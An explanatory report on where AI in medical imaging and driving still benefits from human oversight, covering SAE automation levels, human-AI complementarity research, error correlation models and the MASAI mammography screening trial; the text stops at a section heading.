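# Where AI in medicine and driving still needs human oversight

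## What do human oversight and unfamiliar cases mean in medicine and driving?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine and driving mostly means machine learning. Developers give a program many examples, such as X-rays with their diagnoses or recordings of traffic, and the program finds patterns that it applies to new cases. These programs read mammograms, suggest diagnoses, keep cars in their lanes and, in some cities, drive taxis with nobody at the wheel.

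Human oversight is any arrangement in which a person can check, correct, override or stop an AI program's decisions. A radiologist who looks at a computer's risk score and an office worker in Michigan who answers a question from a car in Texas are both overseers, but there is little reason to expect them to contribute the same thing.

### Four ways to divide the work

In the most familiar arrangement, the AI advises and a person decides. When a collision warning beeps in a car, for example, the driver decides whether to brake. In medicine, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a programme in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the risk score the software gives it. Any image that scores 10 goes to a meeting where the two radiologists and a programme director can see the score and decide whether the woman needs further tests.

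Alternatively, the AI decides and a person reviews every case. One example is a car that steers, accelerates and brakes while its driver watches the road. Another would be a program that drafts a report on every chest X-ray for a radiologist to check and sign. This can look much like advice, but here the machine's decision stands if the reviewer does nothing or signs without looking carefully.

Under a deferral arrangement, the AI decides most cases and refers those it is unsure about to a person. A hospital might let software clear the scans it scores as plainly normal and send the rest to a radiologist. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an example from driving. On 12 January 2026, an empty car operated by Waymo, a driverless taxi company, stopped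 in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was picking up pupils. The car prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car drove past. There was no crash, and the investigation was still open when the NTSB published the report. The incident shows that referring a case to a person does not guarantee a correct answer, although a single incident cannot establish how often remote staff make mistakes.

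Finally, the AI can act alone. A program might grade photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and issue the result without a doctor opening the image. A driverless taxi also acts alone when it finishes its trip without contacting anybody. The same car can move between arrangements within minutes. The Waymo car, for example, acted alone until it reached the bus.

The experimental evidence does not cover these four evenly. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields, and in more than 95% of the systems the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Much less of that research concerns deferral, which is how driverless cars use people.

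### Driving levels and the operational design domain

The standard vocabulary for automation in cars comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineers' association. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation wherever a typically skilled person could drive). The middle three matter most for oversight, and two questions separate them.

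| SAE level | Who must watch the road | Who must respond when the system fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The driver, throughout | The driver, immediately |
| 3, conditional automation | The system | The person in the driver's seat, after a request from the system or an obvious fault such as a burst tyre |
| 4, high automation | The system | The system, which can bring the car to a stable stop by itself |

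At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but it can recognise only some of the events on a road, so the driver has to watch for the others. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, summarises this as "You drive, you monitor."

At Level 3, the person may stop watching but must remain able to notice an alert, as someone can notice a fire alarm without listening for it. In SAE International's example, when a radar sensor fails, the system asks the person to take over, slows down and keeps driving for several seconds while the person gets ready. At Level 4, nobody has to respond. The system may still alert a passenger that the motorway is about to end, but if the passenger is asleep, the car stops safely on its own. Level 4 also allows remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere supplies information or advice, because the car still does all the driving.

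The table describes the duties each person is expected to perform. Whether people actually perform them is a separate, empirical question. Under the SAE scheme, for example, a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it".

A driving system's automation level applies only within its operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds, times of day and other conditions in which it is designed to work. This set can be narrow. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), Level 3 systems of the same generation as Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot worked only on approved German motorways, in good weather and at up to 60 km/h, until regulators and manufacturers raised the speeds; Drive Pilot's limit went to 95 km/h. All the conditions must hold at once, so a car on an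 unapproved road is outside the domain even in clear weather.

A car may leave its domain only briefly. A Level 3 system that needs visible lane lines, for example, may use its map or the car ahead to get through a short faded stretch, then request a takeover (the person resumes driving) if the lines disappear for longer. Unexpected situations can also arise inside the domain. In SAE International's example of remote assistance, a driverless car meets unannounced roadworks and cannot find a way round until a person supplies a new path.

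### Counting errors in screening

Medical studies need different terms because a test can either miss a disease or flag a healthy patient. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. The table illustrates both with invented figures for 1,000 screened patients.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the patient | 8 | 99 | 107 |
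| Test clears the patient | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The test in the table has a sensitivity of 80% (8 out of 10) and a specificity of 90% (891 out of 990). Because so few patients have cancer, only about one in 13 of those flagged has it. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a program that cleared everybody would miss every cancer but still be right 990 times in 1,000, compared with 899 for the test.

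Improving one of the two measures usually worsens the other. If the developers lower the score at which the program raises a flag, it might find 9 of the 10 cancers but also flag 198 healthy people. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against 99 more false alarms. Readers need both numbers to judge a claim that an AI outperforms a radiologist, or that a radiologist improves on an AI.

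The human reading that AI is compared with also varies by country. Double reading is standard in Europe, where two readers examine each mammogram and a third person, the arbiter, settles disagreements. In the United States, one reader is the norm. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that screening in the United Kingdom produces more than 2 million examinations a year.

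A second reader finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms, which arbitration is meant to reduce. Robinson and Johnston, in an abstract within *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology* (2024), report that two readers detect 6% to 15% more cancers than one. They also reviewed two years of cases at one screening unit in which two trained readers disagreed about the same images. Of the 815 women involved, consensus meetings recalled 312 for further tests, which found 40 cancers.

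It is not settled how independent the second reading should be. Readers who cannot see each other's opinion recall more women and find more cancers, yet UK reporting systems let the second reader see the first reader's verdict. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* notes that European guidelines suggest double reading with consensus or arbitration but do not specify whether the two readings should be independent. The same question arises when software replaces one reader. Because of double reading, "the human alone" in a European screening study may be two or three people, so the study's results do not carry over directly to an American clinic with one reader.

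### Unfamiliar, rare and hard cases

A machine-learning system's performance depends on how closely the cases it is used on match its training examples. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, call a case in-distribution if it follows the same statistical distribution as the training set and out-of-distribution if it follows a different one. In practice, an out-of-distribution case differs from the training data in a way that can make the learned patterns fail.

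If developers train a program on chest X-rays of adults from one hospital's machines, another adult's X-ray from that hospital is in-distribution. A small child's X-ray, or an adult's X-ray from a different make of machine, may be out-of-distribution. If developers train a driving system on dry, sunny streets, another sunny junction is in-distribution, but a street with snow over the lane markings is not. This mismatch between training data and new cases is called distribution shift, and it can come from the patients, the equipment, the place or the passage of time.

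Researchers usually test AI by splitting one dataset at random, training the system on one part and testing it on the other. Because the test cases resemble the training cases, the results don't show how the system handles unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues argue that this tests the AI under the best conditions for it and leaves people little to contribute. In their own experiments, they kept some kinds of cases out of training to use as unfamiliar test cases. For instance, a system that predicts reoffending can be trained only on older defendants and tested on younger ones.

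The operational design domain (ODD) is different from the training distribution, though the two are easily confused, partly because ODD looks so similar to OOD, the abbreviation for "out of distribution". Designers choose the domain and write it down, whereas the distribution is whatever the data happen to contain, and nobody may have a full description of it. A situation can therefore fall inside one and outside the other. The roadworks in SAE International's example are inside the domain but could well look unlike anything in the training data. A manufacturer may also exclude a road from the domain for business reasons, such as revenue or its appetite for risk, even though the training data include plenty of similar roads.

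"Unusual" cases are also not all of one kind, and it matters which kind is meant.

- A rare event seldom happens. It can still be in-distribution: a driver may never meet a horse on a motorway, but developers can put thousands of simulated ones into the training data.
- A hard event is one that people or machines often get wrong, however many examples they have seen. Faint early breast cancers are hard. When experts go back to earlier mammograms knowing the diagnosis, 20–25% of interval cancers (those diagnosed between screening rounds) are reported to have been visible, according to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*.
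- An out-of-distribution event differs from one particular system's training data. It need be neither rare nor hard. When a hospital replaces its scanner, every image from that day on may be out-of-distribution for the old software, while the radiologists barely notice.

The argument for human oversight differs between rare events, hard cases and cases outside the training data. If developers prepared the AI for a rare event, it may have trained on far more relevant examples than any doctor or driver sees in a career. In a hard case, a human second opinion helps only if the person and the AI tend to make different mistakes. The argument for a human is most natural when a case falls outside the training data, because people don't depend on that dataset. Liu and colleagues start from the hypothesis that people "might be robust against distribution shift", but people also meet situations they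 have never seen before.

### Augmentation and complementarity

Claims that a person and an AI "work well together" usually conflate two standards. Augmentation means that the person with the AI does better than the person alone. Complementarity is stricter because it requires the two together to do better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this synergy, and they illustrate the difference with a pair of experiments that had the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy and differed only in the task.

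| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, AI help raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, a large augmentation. But people and AI together were still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone, so including people made sense only for reasons other than accuracy. The bird task shows complementarity, because people and AI together were 9 points more accurate than the better of the two alone.

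*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that complementarity is a yes-or-no property. Knowing that a human-AI pair has it therefore doesn't show whether the gain is large enough to justify the person's time. The paper also notes that when there are several possible answers, a pair can settle on one that neither first proposed. So reviewing an AI's suggestion is not always a choice between two fixed opinions.

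Many studies cannot show complementarity, even if it exists, because they never test the AI alone. In a later synthesis of experiments with generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 comparisons of people with and without AI help, only 171 of which included a result for the AI alone. A finding that doctors did better with the tool shows augmentation, but it doesn't show whether the tool would have done better without the doctors.

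### What it means to say that a human is needed

"The human is needed" can mean that results are better with a person involved, such as fewer missed cancers or fewer crashes. It can also mean that a person or company must be accountable if a patient or passenger is injured, or that the law requires a person. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a sensible goal where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. Liu and colleagues note that many researchers want people to keep the final say in medical diagnosis on ethical and legal grounds, regardless of the accuracy figures.

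Recent decisions by carmakers show how much these meanings can differ. S&P Global reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series in 2026. S&P Global also expects Mercedes-Benz to drop Level 3 from the S-Class and EQS, and says both companies are introducing advanced Level 2 systems. It attributes the changes to high cost, weak demand, slow regulation and liability, which it says falls on the manufacturer from Level 3 upwards and on the driver at Level 2. Buyers of these cars will therefore still have to watch the road, but none of those reasons is evidence that a watching driver prevents crashes. Legislators and courts have to settle accountability and legal duty, but trials and crash records can test whether the person improves the result, which is the main question here.

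## When does a person working with an AI do better than either alone?

On average, a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone, according to the main result of a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They started with 5,126 papers and kept 74. A paper qualified only if it described an original experiment and reported scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, along with the number of participants and the spread of their scores. The 74 papers contained 106 experiments, many of which tested several set-ups or measures, for a total of 370 comparisons.

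The experiments used different measures of performance, such as accuracy, error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result into Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a slight correction for small samples. A g of −0.5 means the combination scored half a standard deviation below what it was compared with. Researchers conventionally treat 0.2 as a small difference, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

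On average, the combinations did slightly worse than the better of the person and the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. They did better than the person alone (g = 0.64, 0.53 to 0.74). The combinations therefore showed substantial augmentation but, on average, no complementarity. The 0.64 may be somewhat too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments are more likely to be published when AI help improves on the unaided person. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

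### Which tasks, and which partner is stronger

The average hides large differences between experiments. Two features of an experiment went with a better or worse result.

| Experiments | g against the better of person and AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person stronger than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
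| AI stronger than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, the participant chooses from a fixed set of options. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the study, gives diagnosing medical cases and spotting deepfakes as examples. In a creation task, the participant produces something open-ended, such as a summary or an image. Only 34 of the 370 comparisons came from creation tasks, too few to establish that the combination does better than either alone on them, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Most of the medical work in which oversight matters, such as deciding whether a scan shows cancer, consists of decision tasks, where the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

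Whether the person or the AI was better at the task made a bigger difference. When people were better, the team outperformed both, but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This hypothesis would fit the bird and hotel-review results described earlier, but the experiments did not test it directly.

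All of these studies appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the AI in them is far weaker than what is available now. The pattern can still hold, but some tasks may now belong in a different row. If people were better than the AI at a task in 2021 but are worse than it today, the encouraging 0.46 no longer applies to that task.

There are other reasons not to generalize from −0.23 to all human oversight. About 98% of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital or car. In nearly all the experiments, the person and the AI both worked on the whole problem. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of a task in advance, and the average for those three (g = 0.22, interval −0.42 to 0.87) is too uncertain to support a conclusion. Most experiments also scored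 overall accuracy, which would not reveal whether a person caught a few disastrous errors. As Vaccaro and colleagues point out, such a person could still be worth having even if they slightly lowered average accuracy.

### Feedback and learning

Participants in these experiments may also have done badly because they never found out whether the AI was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and recorded what chances participants had to learn. The typical participant attended a single session, had no practice and worked through about 30 cases without being told the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

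Berger and colleagues posted their re-analysis in December 2025 and revised it in August 2026. The revised figures below again compare the combination with the better of the person alone and the AI alone, with 95% credible intervals in brackets.

| Comparisons | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Those where the AI's answers came with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

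Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss in performance. One plausible reason is that an explanation makes an answer more persuasive whether or not it is right, and only people who see the outcomes can learn which explanations to distrust. With feedback, the estimate is positive, but it is based on only 24 comparisons and its interval includes zero. The difference between explanations with and without feedback is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94.

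This evidence is suggestive at best, because none of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that would settle the question. If they are right about feedback, medicine has a problem, because feedback helps people learn only when it is accurate and prompt. A radiologist who clears a mammogram may not hear about a missed cancer until the woman is diagnosed between screening rounds, and perhaps not even then.

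### Why different errors matter more than equal skill

Suppose a person and an AI read the same 100 scans. If both are wrong about the same 20, nobody can get more than 80 right by choosing between their answers. The table gives other possibilities, with invented figures.

| Person right | AI right | Both wrong | Most that choosing between them can get right | Largest gain over the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
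| 80 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| 80 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| 80 | 80 | 4 | 96 | 16 |
| 80 | 70 | 0 | 100 | 20 |

The person can't improve on the AI that reads 90 of the 100 scans correctly, because they also misread the 10 it gets wrong. They can add the most to the AI that reads only 70 correctly, because they are right about all 30 of its mistakes. If two readers each misread 20% of the scans and their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect them to share four errors (20% of 20%).

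A person can't improve much on an AI that is right 98 times in 100, since there are only two mistakes to catch. When the AI is less accurate, the benefit of working together depends on whether the person and the AI fail on the same cases.

The table shows only what is possible. To get there, somebody has to pick the right answer when the two disagree. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reduce this to simple bookkeeping. Assume that when the person and the AI agree, the final decision is the answer they share. Then:

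- The team's gain over the AI alone is the share of cases in which the person rightly overrules the AI, minus the share in which the person wrongly overrules it.
- The team's gain over the person alone is the share of cases in which the person rightly switches to the AI's answer, minus the share in which the switch is a mistake.

Complementarity requires the person and the AI together to be more accurate than either alone. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the team only has to beat the AI. The case for having a person supervise a more accurate AI therefore depends on whether the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. A hospital could measure this if it recorded the person's first answer, the AI's answer, the final decision and the eventual diagnosis.

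### When nobody knows how good the AI is

A hospital with years of records could estimate how often its doctors and its AI make the same mistakes, but someone using a new model, or an old model on a new task, usually can't. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Byun and Wilder work out what an expert must believe about an AI to be guaranteed to benefit from using it.

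In the model, θ (theta) is the true value the expert wants to estimate, such as how much a tumour will shrink compared with the average. The expert's estimate is φH and the AI's is φAI. Each follows the truth with some random error. Variance (Var) measures how widely a quantity spreads, and covariance (Cov) measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. A vertical bar means "for a given value of", so Var(φH|θ) is the spread of the expert's estimates when the truth stays the same.

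Experts can easily ask the AI about many cases and see how often it agrees with them, but checking how closely its answers track the truth is harder because it requires real outcomes. Byun and Wilder therefore treat the covariance between the truth and the AI's answers, Cov(θ, φAI), as unknown and everything the expert can observe as known.

Now suppose the expert adds a small multiple, b, of the AI's signal to their own estimate. The average squared error changes by

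b² · Var(φAI) − 2b · Cov(θ − φH, φAI)

The first term is the cost of adding a noisy signal. The second is the benefit, and it depends on θ − φH, the amount by which the expert's estimate is too low. If the AI's signal tends to be high when the expert is too low, a small enough b reduces the error. Byun and Wilder show that this covariance can be split into a useful part and a harmful part:

Cov(θ − φH, φAI) = Cov(θ, φAI) · Var(φH|θ)/Var(φH) − Cov(φH, φAI|θ)

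An AI helps an expert by adding information about the truth, but it helps less when the expert's estimates are already precise. Errors that the expert and the AI share make their joint judgment worse.

An expert who wants a guarantee must assume the worst about both. Let δ be the smallest covariance that the AI's signal might have with the truth, and γ the largest covariance that the two errors might have with each other. Then there is a positive b that helps in every case the expert considers possible if, and only if,

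γ < δ · Var(φH|θ)/Var(φH)

The better the expert, the smaller the shared error γ must be for the guarantee to hold. With Var(θ) = 1 and the scaling that Byun and Wilder use, the ratio on the right is 1 minus the share of the variance in the truth that the expert's estimates explain. If δ = 0.4, γ must stay below 0.2 for an expert who explains half the variance (a ratio of 0.5) and below 0.08 for one who explains 80% (a ratio of 0.2).

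Even when the condition holds, the guaranteed benefit can be tiny. Its maximum is the square of the gap between the condition's two sides, divided by Var(φAI). For the expert who explains half the variance, with γ = 0.1 and Var(φAI) = 1, the maximum is 0.01, which is 2% of the initial squared error of 0.5.

If γ is zero or negative, meaning the two errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, any δ above zero is enough. If the condition fails, the AI may still help, but the expert can't be sure of that in advance. Byun and Wilder call a guaranteed gain complementarity, but they compare the combination only with the expert alone, so it is what is usually called augmentation. The two are the same when the expert is better than the AI, because a combination that beats the expert then also beats the AI.

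People often fail to benefit from AI, and two models give different explanations. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models an ideal decision-maker who knows how the AI's signal relates to the truth. Such a person can never do worse with the AI than without it, so in this model any failure must come from people using the signal badly. In Byun and Wilder's model, a perfectly rational expert may ignore the AI if they don't know how good it is and aren't willing to take the risk of relying on it. In both models, the AI helps less when its information overlaps with the expert's, and better experts have less to gain.

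### Do people and language models make the same mistakes?

Byun and Wilder then measured the shared error, using GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. In ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions about real events and data, the errors of expert forecasters and the model had a correlation of 0.963, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In a collection of 43 social science survey experiments, where people and the model predicted the size of each effect, the correlation was 0.216. Both correlations are positive, which is the difficult case for the expert.

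The 0.963 deserves some caution because the sample, or the way it was coded, looks unusual. The human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514 and the model's had 0.451, but answering 50% to every question would give an error of 0.25 or less. The 0.216 is probably more reliable, but neither number comes from medicine or driving.

Byun and Wilder also tried to change the model's errors by telling it, for example, to predict and correct the human error, to reason differently from a human forecaster, or to take a contrarian position. The correlation changed from positive to negative in only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and dataset, when they asked for contrarian predictions about the survey experiments.

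The contrarian instruction made the model less accurate, raising its squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but it also moved the correlation with human errors from 0.216 to −0.338. When Byun and Wilder combined the model's predictions with the human ones, the error fell to 0.00490, compared with 0.00510 for the standard instruction and 0.00524 for the best use of the human predictions alone. The less accurate model therefore produced better combined predictions, although the gain was small.

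In their last test, they checked whether a rule for combining human and AI predictions still works on a new topic. They fitted the weights for the two predictions on all topics but one, applied them to the remaining topic, and compared the result with weights fitted on that topic itself. The results varied widely. For survey experiments about attitudes to immigration, the weights from other topics gave about six times the error of the topic's own weights (2.94 against 0.47, in thousandths). For a group of ForecastBench questions about prices, the weights from other topics did better (0.178 against 0.343), perhaps because they were fitted on more data. For several topics there was hardly any difference.

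Byun and Wilder could not find a reliable warning sign. The relationship between human and AI predictions can be observed without knowing the right answers, but it only sometimes shifted along with the error. A hospital that has learned how far to trust its AI on one kind of patient should therefore not assume that the same level of trust suits another. Byun and Wilder tested a formula for weighing the two predictions, whereas the experiment by Liu and colleagues, covered later, gave people unfamiliar cases.

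### Combining two answers by calculation

In most of the experiments so far, a person saw the AI's answer and decided what to do with it. The alternative is to collect both answers separately and combine them with a statistical model. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) did this with 145 participants and five image-recognition programs. The participants and programs classified photographs of everyday things, such as bears, boats and ovens, distorted with varying amounts of noise. The participants also rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

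The model assumes that each classifier, human or machine, has a hidden score for every possible label, and that the correct label tends to score higher than the others. The human and machine scores can be correlated. From images with known answers, the model estimates how accurate each classifier is, how its confidence relates to its accuracy and how strong the correlation is. For a new image, it infers the most probable label from both classifiers' answers and confidence.

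The method needs a set of cases with known answers that both the person and the AI have judged. It also needs a confidence score from the AI, and works best with one from the person too. At the highest level of noise, the combination was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 73.8% without the person's confidence ratings and 70.1% without the AI's scores. Getting the known answers is likely to be the main obstacle in practice, particularly for rare diseases.

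Steyvers and colleagues used a different standard for complementarity, under which a person paired with a machine had to do better than both a pair of people and a pair of machines. This comparison is close to the choice facing a European screening programme, which already pays for two readers and could replace one with software.

Pairs of a person and a machine had an advantage because their errors were less alike. The correlation between their errors was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two machines. Adding a machine to a person could therefore help more than adding a second person, even when the machine was less accurate than the people.

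A person and a machine do better together than two people or two machines only if the partners are close enough in strength. Under the formula that Steyvers and colleagues derive, if the correlation is 0.4 between a person and a machine and 0.7 between two of the same kind, the stronger partner's signal must be less than about 1.3 times as strong as the weaker one's. Above that ratio, pairing the stronger partner with another of its own kind works better. A lower correlation between person and machine would raise the limit, but there would still be a limit even at zero correlation.

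*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) reports similar results for people and language models on two forecasting benchmarks. The combination did better than either alone when their confidence matched their accuracy and they made different mistakes. A simple regression also worked better than the more elaborate Bayesian model, which suggests that the gain doesn't depend on sophisticated statistics.

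These successes help explain the losses in the meta-analysis. People and AI often have different information, and a calculation can make use of both. A person who sees the AI's answer has to decide in each case, usually without feedback, whether to believe the AI or their own judgement, and much of the potential gain seems to be lost in that decision. However, the statistical approach doesn't provide human oversight, because the person has no final say.

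### From volunteers to specialists

Much of this research relies on online workers and students. Vaccaro and colleagues also included studies of doctors and found no significant effect of participant type, but a non-significant difference across such varied experiments doesn't show that specialists and volunteers behave alike.

Experiments with lay participants can still show that a way of displaying AI advice changes how people use it, and the arithmetic of shared errors applies to anyone. But these experiments can't show how large the effect would be for radiologists, because that depends on the radiologists' own accuracy and on which errors they share with the AI. Specialists may also know things the AI doesn't, such as the patient's history, which laboratory tasks usually leave out. Years of practice might make them better at spotting the AI's mistakes, or just more attached to their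 own opinions.

Campagner and colleagues analysed seven datasets in which clinicians gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76 | 80 | 77 | Simulated |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59 | 70 | 66 | Simulated |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73 | 83 | 78 | Simulated |
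| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 78 | 81 | 80 | Simulated |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 | Simulated |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77 | 73 | 80 | Real |
| Spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 | Real |

These results follow the same pattern as the meta-analysis. Adding the clinicians lowered the AI's accuracy in the four datasets where the AI was stronger, but in the three where the clinicians were stronger, the combination was more accurate than either alone. The largest gain, for spinal X-rays, comes from only seven orthopaedists and 12 images, so its exact size is uncertain. The colorectal result is more reliable because it comes from 21 endoscopists and 504 video clips.

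In the four failures, clinicians lost accuracy mainly by sticking to their own mistakes, rather than through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's errors. In Campagner and colleagues' counts across those four datasets, clinicians who were initially wrong when the AI was right still ended up wrong in 1,339 of 2,016 decisions (66%). Clinicians who were initially right when the AI was wrong ended up wrong in only 169 of 1,188 (14%). Having to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may have encouraged clinicians to stick to their own. Campagner and colleagues instead attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts do not support that explanation.

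When the radiologists reading knee MRIs kept their own answer against the AI's, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. The endoscopists who looked at colorectal lesions were right 954 times and wrong 251 times when they did the same. Both groups were specialists working in their own field, but the endoscopists were more accurate than their AI to begin with, while the radiologists were less accurate than theirs.

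Even these datasets don't closely match clinical work. Five of the seven used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may not resemble a real one's, and the overlap between human and machine mistakes determines the result. The datasets match driving even less well, because all the participants could study each case before answering, whereas a driver who has to correct a car may have only a few seconds to notice that anything is wrong.

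## In which medical imaging tasks does a radiologist still add to the AI?

Most of the clinical datasets in the previous section were small and used a simulated AI. Radiology departments have also tested commercial AI systems on thousands of real patients, and some of these studies used the patients' later diagnoses or deaths to check whether the person or the software was right. The results differ between tasks, and sometimes between steps of the same task.

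### How the MASAI trial worked

In Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), researchers in south-west Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. They left 19 women out of the analysis. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe what happened to each mammogram in the AI group:

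1. The software, Transpara, gave the mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. About a tenth of all mammograms fell into each score.
2. Mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two.
3. The radiologists could see the score while they read. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists had instructions to switch these marks on only at the end of their own reading.
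4. The radiologists then cleared the woman, recalled her for more tests or sent a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. For the riskiest 1% of mammograms, their instructions were to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The same 16 radiologists read both groups, rolling a die before each session to choose which one. Even mammograms with a score of 1 had a human reader, so the software's score determined how much human attention a woman got, but she was never declared healthy by the software alone.

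The table combines results from Hernström and colleagues with the final results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
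| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, the radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and did 44% fewer readings. The rate of false alarms hardly changed.

### What the 12% reduction means

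Cutting the readings by almost half could have led to more missed cancers. The trial's main aim was therefore to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method was not worse than double reading by more than a margin chosen in advance. The researchers chose 20%, so the trial would succeed if it could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times that of double reading.

The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial narrowly succeeded because the upper end of that range was below the limit of 1.2. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a decrease of 0.21 interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from a decrease of 0.70 to an increase of 0.28.

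Much of the coverage reported the ratio of 0.88 as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a text from *The Lancet*, presents this as a finding, and Femtech Insider repeats it from the software's maker. The figure is the trial's best single estimate, but it comes from 82 interval cancers against 93, and chance could easily produce a difference that small (p = 0.41). An expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls it nonsignificant. The press text's figure of "27% fewer" aggressive cancers is also uncertain. It compares 43 cases with 59, and a rough interval calculated from those counts runs from 51% fewer to 8% more.

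The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it may overstate the benefit to patients. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings (interval cancers). If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the number of interval cancers should have fallen much further. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 53 were invasive, and Hernström and colleagues report that these extra invasive cancers were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Finding them early is probably useful, but two years of follow-up is too short to measure the benefit.

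The MASAI trial is strong evidence that AI helps radiologists read mammograms, but it can't show whether radiologists add to the AI, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the AI alone. According to ecancer, Gommers says the trial does not support replacing radiologists, since at least one still read every mammogram. This fairly describes what the trial tested, but it isn't evidence that the remaining radiologist was necessary.

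### What radiologists found in scans the AI called normal

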